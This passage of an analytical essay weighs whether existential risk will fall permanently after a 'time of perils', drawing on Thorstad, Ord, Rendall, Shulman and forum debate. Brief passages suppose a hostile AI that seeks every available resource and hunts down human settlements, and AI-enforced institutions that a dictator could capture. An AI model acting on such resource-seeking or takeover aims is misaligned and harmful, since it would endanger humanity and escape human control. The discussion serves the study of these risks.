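Distance would protect people better if they lived around many different stars, because nothing can travel faster than light and a warning might arrive years before the danger. Thorstad replies that such settlement is many millennia away. If humanity had to settle other stars to become secure, it might also have to make some of the irreversible choices that Ord wants to leave until after the long reflection.

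In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Matthew Rendall (2024) replies that not every settlement has to be safe. Some groups would leave Earth for religious or moral reasons, or specifically to protect humanity from extinction, and might cut off all contact with other worlds. A hostile AI or a dangerous idea that spreads by radio could not reach them if they received no transmissions. If there were enough settlements, humanity could have a large future even if only a minority of them survived.

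In the comments, Rendall suggested that ten settlements within the solar system might be enough for some to isolate themselves. One reader objected that an AI able to wipe out humanity on Earth could send a probe to find them, since a present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years. Rendall thought an AI was unlikely to have a motive for this, and that defenders would have the advantage over such distances. The reader replied that an AI that wanted every available resource would have the same motive on Pluto as on Earth. Another reader said the settlements would probably need very advanced technology to stay alive, and might depend on Earth for supplies.

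Isolation also doesn't reduce the dangers that a settlement creates for itself. If ten independent settlements each face a 20% risk per century, and nobody replaces those that fail, the chance that at least one lasts twenty centuries is about 11%, compared with about 1% for a single settlement. The chance that at least one lasts a hundred centuries is about 2 in a billion. For Rendall's isolated settlements to last, they must either found new settlements faster than old ones die out or become much safer than Earth is now, through wisdom, good government or some other means.

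Rendall does not claim that space settlement will probably save humanity, and accepts that it could create new risks. In a follow-up, *Extinction risk and longtermism* (2024), Rendall suggests a 5% or 10% probability that something will ensure humanity's long-term survival, with space settlement as one possibility. When a reader asked why 5% rather than 0.5% or 50%, Rendall called the figure a subjective judgement, but was fairly confident that 0.5% was too low.

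## How likely the fall must be, and whether AI could bring it

Rendall's 5% would be a gloomy forecast, but it may be enough for a longtermist, because even a small chance of a lasting fall in risk could give survival this century enormous expected value. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, whom Thorstad quotes in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), argues that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation.

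The table applies this to the earlier example of a 10% cut in this century's risk, with a two-century perilous period at 20% risk per century. The calculation is illustrative, comes from neither side, and assumes that risk stays at 20% forever if the fall doesn't happen.

| Credence that risk falls | Falls to 1%, then shrinks by a tenth each century | Falls to 0.01% and stays there |
|---|---|---|
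| 100% | 145,000v | 160v |
| 50% | 72,000v | 80v |
| 1% | 1,450v | 1.7v |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.5v | 0.1v |

If someone gives the fall in existential risk a 50% chance, efforts to reduce the risk now keep half the value they would have if the fall were certain. At 1 in 100,000 almost none of that value is left, so the dispute depends on how likely we should think the fall is.

### Why the fall might be probable

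Ord gives the fall in risk far better odds than 1%. In *The Precipice* he puts the chance that humanity never suffers an existential catastrophe at about 50%. He puts its chance of surviving this century at five in six, which implies a 60% chance (0.5 ÷ 5/6) of surviving all later centuries if it survives this one. A risk that started at one in six and shrank by a quarter each century would produce roughly this figure. Ord therefore doesn't assume that his plan will succeed, since his numbers leave a 40% chance of a later catastrophe even if humanity gets through this century.

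The researcher Carl Shulman (2022), in *Comment on 'The discount rate is not zero'*, gives seven reasons to think that existential risk will approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives:

- Wealth and technology will protect people against natural disasters.
- Cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation will protect them against biological threats.
- Advanced technology will let neutral countries survive a nuclear winter.
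- Cheap local production will shorten supply chains, so industry can regrow after a disruption.
- Space settlement will protect humanity against local disasters.
- AI that shares human aims will block threats from AI that does not, along with many other dangers.
- Advanced technology will make stable policies possible. AI police could enforce a ban on war with weapons of mass destruction for billions of years, and the world will probably keep changing until it reaches some stable state.

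Shulman thinks humanity is more than 50% likely to reach a robust state of this kind, and believes Ord agrees. To avoid concluding that civilisation has a very long life expectancy, one would have to be more than 99% sure that no such state will arrive.

Some of the seven reasons matter more than others. Natural disasters and nuclear war contribute very little to Ord's total risk estimate, so protection against asteroids and nuclear winter would barely lower it. Most of the fall would have to come from better biological defences, aligned AI and stable policies. Shulman states each of these in a sentence, without a model or an estimate of how much it would reduce risk.

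The idea that the world will keep changing until it reaches a stable state is more general, but extinction is also a stable state. Suppose that each century brings a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 5% chance of lasting safety, until one of them happens. Humanity then has a one in five chance of reaching safety. If safety is worth 9 million v, as in the earlier example, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth about 36,000v. Safety would take twenty centuries on average if no catastrophe came first. If it always took exactly twenty, the same cut would be worth only about 2,600v. Thorstad's requirement that the perilous period be short is therefore too strict, because a reasonable chance that it will be short is enough.

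Shulman also appeals to the climate economist Martin Weitzman's result that when people are unsure which discount rate is right, the lowest plausible rate dominates over long periods. Rendall's *Extinction risk and longtermism* applies similar reasoning to two estimates of extinction risk, one of 0.1% a year from the economist Nicholas Stern and one at least ten times lower from Yew-Kwang Ng. At Stern's rate, humanity has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving another 10,000 years. At a tenth of that rate, the chance is 37%. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should put the chance of survival at about 18%, whereas a single rate halfway between them would give 0.4%. Nearly all of the 18% comes from the lower rate, because if the higher one is right, humanity will almost certainly be gone by then.

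This raises the expected length of the future, but it doesn't by itself raise the value of cutting risk today. In Thorstad's Simple Model, a 10% cut is worth 0.1v whether the constant risk is high or low, so it is also worth 0.1v to someone who is unsure which. One participant in the forum discussion of Thorstad's argument warned that it is easy to combine the large benefit of reducing risk in worlds that are always dangerous with the long future of worlds that are always safe, although no single world has both. Weitzman's point helps the longtermist only when the uncertainty is about how low risk will go after a dangerous present.

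Another commenter argued that surviving for many centuries is itself evidence of low risk. If a basketball team expected to win 30% of its games wins more than half, the team was probably better than people thought, not just lucky. Similarly, in most worlds where humanity survives the next 79 centuries, the risk was fairly low, so the 80th will probably be fairly safe too. Suppose someone thinks a constant risk of 20% per century and one of 0.1% are equally likely. If humanity survives ten centuries, that person should then be about 90% confident in the lower figure.

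The argument shows that a single constant rate poorly summarizes what people believe about the distant future, but it doesn't show that anything will make humanity safer. Survivors would learn that risk had been low, but people now cannot count on being among them.

### How improbable is a permanent fall?

Thorstad conceded in the forum discussion that even a one in a million chance of a strong version of the time of perils hypothesis would, on many assumptions, make reducing risk astronomically valuable. He denied that longtermists had justified even that probability. Few quantities in nature rise for a time, drop to almost nothing and then stay there forever, so before hearing any argument he would put the probability below one in a million, perhaps below one in a billion.

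He also stressed that the kind of fall matters. Humanity will probably invent more dangerous technologies and have more reckless leaders, so risk might fall and then rise again from time to time. Suppose that after the two perilous centuries there is no risk except in one century out of every hundred, when it returns to 20%. A 10% cut in today's risk would then be worth about 8v, compared with 145,000v in the example where risk keeps shrinking. A longtermist who is 50% confident that risk will fall may be much less confident that it will never rise again.

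Small doubts also compound, which Thorstad calls "shedding zeroes". A 1% credence in the fall reduces the 145,000v to 1,450v. If the moral theory behind the calculation also has only a one in ten chance of being right, and the alternatives give the cut little value, about 145v is left. Another tenfold discount, for the possibility that the future will be bad, would leave 14.5v. Longtermists who expect enormous growth in value start with many more zeroes, but that growth is also uncertain.

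The most direct challenge to Thorstad's low prior came from a commenter who compared the time of perils hypothesis with its rivals. Humanity's long survival makes it hard to believe that risk was always high, so a pessimist who thinks it is high now must accept that it rose suddenly. It could then stay high or fall again, and permanently high risk is a surprising hypothesis too. The commenter thought that without strong arguments for permanently high risk, nobody should give the time of perils less than a 10% chance. The commenter suggested that someone frozen today and woken in the 41st century would hardly expect the world to be as perilous as it is now.

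Another commenter replied that the sleeper's expectation depends partly on having survived to wake up. This commenter also listed simple patterns that would keep risk high, in which it follows a rising trend, changes only through rare jumps, or oscillates so slowly that the present danger lasts a long time. A short perilous period followed by very low risk is only one way risk could fall. The first commenter accepted much of this and guessed that such considerations might justify between 90% and 99.9% confidence against the hypothesis. Even 99.9% confidence would leave it a 1 in 1,000 chance, which makes the cut worth about 145v in the most favourable example. The second commenter doubted that priors could settle much without a careful look at technology, but would also have been surprised if a short perilous period proved overwhelmingly improbable.

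Thorstad had used a credence of 1 in 100,000 as an example. In the comments, someone who took this as his view offered him a bet on whether he would come to think the hypothesis more likely than not within ten years. Thorstad would pay $2,000 if he did and win $1 if he didn't. A person whose credence really is 1 in 100,000, and who responds rationally to evidence, has at most a 1 in 50,000 chance of ever reaching 50%, so the expected loss from the $2,000 payment would be about four cents. Another commenter objected that Thorstad might change his mind for cultural reasons, which would not show that his earlier credence was too low. The bet illustrates how confident one has to be to hold such a low credence, but it isn't evidence for or against the hypothesis.

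In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, from December 2025, Thorstad calls the longtermist reply the "nontrivial probability gambit" and complains that its users assign the time of perils hypothesis a probability such as 1% without offering new evidence. Anyone can invent a scenario with enormous stakes, such as a "time of carols" in which everyone must listen to Christmas carols for ever, and high stakes are no reason to believe in it. The time of perils hypothesis also combines several claims: that risk this century is 10–20%, that it will drop within a few centuries, that the drop will be four or five orders of magnitude, and that risk will then stay low without exception for perhaps a million or a billion years. Thorstad thinks it is not obvious that the combination deserves a probability near 1%, or even near 1 in 100,000.

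A commenter under the post, evidently Yetter-Chappell, replied that the 1% was an illustration meant to correct a mistake in Thorstad's published work, which dismissed the hypothesis because the arguments for it were "inconclusive". The commenter added that the carols scenario is far less credible than the time of perils.

Yetter-Chappell is right that inconclusive arguments are not enough for Thorstad's conclusion, though someone still has to justify the 1%, as Thorstad says. But Thorstad's list makes the hypothesis look less likely than it is. Pessimists already accept the claim about present risk, and the other claims support one another. A cause strong enough to cut risk ten-thousandfold, such as a secure worldwide ban on dangerous weapons, would also be more likely to last than a weak one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner have described conditions under which growing wealth would reduce risk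 quickly and permanently, and nobody has shown that those conditions are absurd. These points make a credence of one in a billion hard to defend, but they don't establish Shulman's 50%, which depends heavily on what AI will do.

### AI as the cause of the fall

Thorstad left AI out of his original argument, but said that the explanation based on AI would become more important if the others failed. David Bernard's 2023 report for Rethink Priorities breaks the case for that explanation into 18 premises in four groups: existential risk is high now, aligned AI can reduce it to a lasting low level, the resulting future will be large and good, and such a future has overwhelming moral importance. The report contains no numerical model.

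Bernard assigns no probabilities to the premises and says that some may be unnecessary. He still considers a low credence in the whole case reasonable, and warns that people who rely on it alone may have to base decisions on probabilities below 1%. The probability of the whole case depends heavily on how doubtful each premise is. If all 18 were necessary and independent, a 90% credence in each would give the whole case a 15% chance, while 75% in each would give it 0.6%. Several premises are probably positively correlated, so the actual probability could be higher than this calculation suggests.

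Developing powerful AI safely could itself end part of the danger. One commenter on Thorstad's argument described AI risk as a one-off test, because a powerful AI on humanity's side would have a head start over any hostile AI that came later. But Thorstad pointed out that Ord's estimates leave a risk of about 8.6% from other human causes, such as engineered pandemics. If that risk recurred every century, humanity would last about twelve more centuries on average. Aligned AI would therefore also have to reduce these other risks and keep them low.

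The argument that AI could bring about the fall in risk addresses one of Thorstad's main doubts, that institutions founded today will not last for millions of years. Human institutions change because their members die, disagree and forget what the founders wanted. In *AGI and Lock-In*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman argue that advanced AI would remove these causes. Digital systems can store a detailed record of an institution's goals in many places and use error correction to keep the copies identical. AI staff could check their work against the record, and the institution could replace any AI that had changed with a new copy. If it had enough power to defend itself, such an institution might pursue the same goals for millions of years or longer. William MacAskill makes the related argument in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that AI could enforce a constitution or treaty long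 after the people who wrote it were gone.

An institution like this could keep a ban on engineered pathogens in force permanently, which treaties between governments cannot guarantee. It would need worldwide reach, so it would be a form of the world governance that Jebari and Adler discuss. They could not establish that such governance would last, but here AI would make it durable. A commenter called Owen suggested that people organised in new ways could also form very robust institutions, but thought this was far out of reach at present.

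A system can last for a billion years without controlling every danger, so durability alone is not enough. Bernard lists several ways AI could fail to bring lasting security: it might make people richer without making them safer, it might speed up the development of other dangerous technologies, or humanity might survive this dangerous period and then enter another.

If a dictator gained control of a durable institution, the error correction that protects a good constitution would protect the dictatorship. AI could therefore bring extinction risk close to zero while existential risk, which includes the risk of permanent dictatorship, remained high until the institution's goals were settled. Shulman's stable state is more than 50% likely to be safe in Ord's sense only if it is also likely to leave humanity free to achieve its potential.

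Thorstad also doubts that AI poses a significant near-term existential risk and that people can tractably reduce it. In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, he lists this among the longtermist claims he finds implausible and poorly supported. If he is right, existential risk this century is well below Ord's estimate, and Thorstad's argument against pessimists applies to fewer people. The remaining risk would still need to fall before humanity was secure.

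AI is much more capable in late 2026 than it was when Thorstad set it aside in 2022, so a forecast of existential risk can no longer reasonably leave it out. Greater capability makes it likelier that AI could one day monitor laboratories or enforce a treaty, but it isn't evidence that people will give AI the right goals or that risk would stay low afterwards. Good safeguards may also take longer to invent than the technology they are meant to control. In an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord recalled that the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their nuclear bomber fleets. Somebody eventually thought of sawing the aircraft in half so that the other side's spy planes could see they were gone. Ord called this the sort of idea people have only after thinking about a problem for a long time.

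### What AI does to the long reflection

If security comes from AI, people may have to make some of the most important choices before the long reflection begins. A participant in Ord's 2020 *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, asked whether avoiding a disaster with AI might require choices that are hard to reverse, including some about what humanity should ultimately value. Another participant thought that the reflection would not need to be long, because aligned AI would help people think much faster, and that most of the work on values would have to be finished before anyone built aligned AI.

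Ord's book contains part of an answer. In passages that MichaelA (2020) collects in *Quotes about the long reflection*, Ord recommends keeping as many options open as possible. He accepts that protecting humanity requires locking in some commitment to avoid catastrophe, but suggests that, as with many constitutions, it should be very difficult rather than impossible to overturn. He also says that some ethical questions may be too urgent to leave until humanity is secure, and that people should explore those while working towards security.

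In a 2018 interview that MichaelA also quotes, MacAskill suggested that AI systems could offer moral arguments, and perhaps create experiences that help people judge those arguments, while humans kept the final decision or handed it over very gradually. He thought it would be reckless to tell a very intelligent AI to work out what is right and then do it, because that would close off too many options.

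These suggestions would let AI provide security without settling the question that the reflection is meant to answer. But a commitment that people can overturn protects less than a permanent one. Suppose that each century there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone overturns the safeguards and catastrophe follows. Humanity would have a 99% chance of completing MacAskill's 10,000 years of reflection, but almost no chance of lasting the 10 million centuries for which Earth may remain habitable. Ord's order could therefore be kept in modified form, with provisional safeguards during the reflection and firmer ones once people had decided what to protect. This is an inference from Ord's remarks, and it works only if whoever controls the AI until then is willing to leave the decision open.
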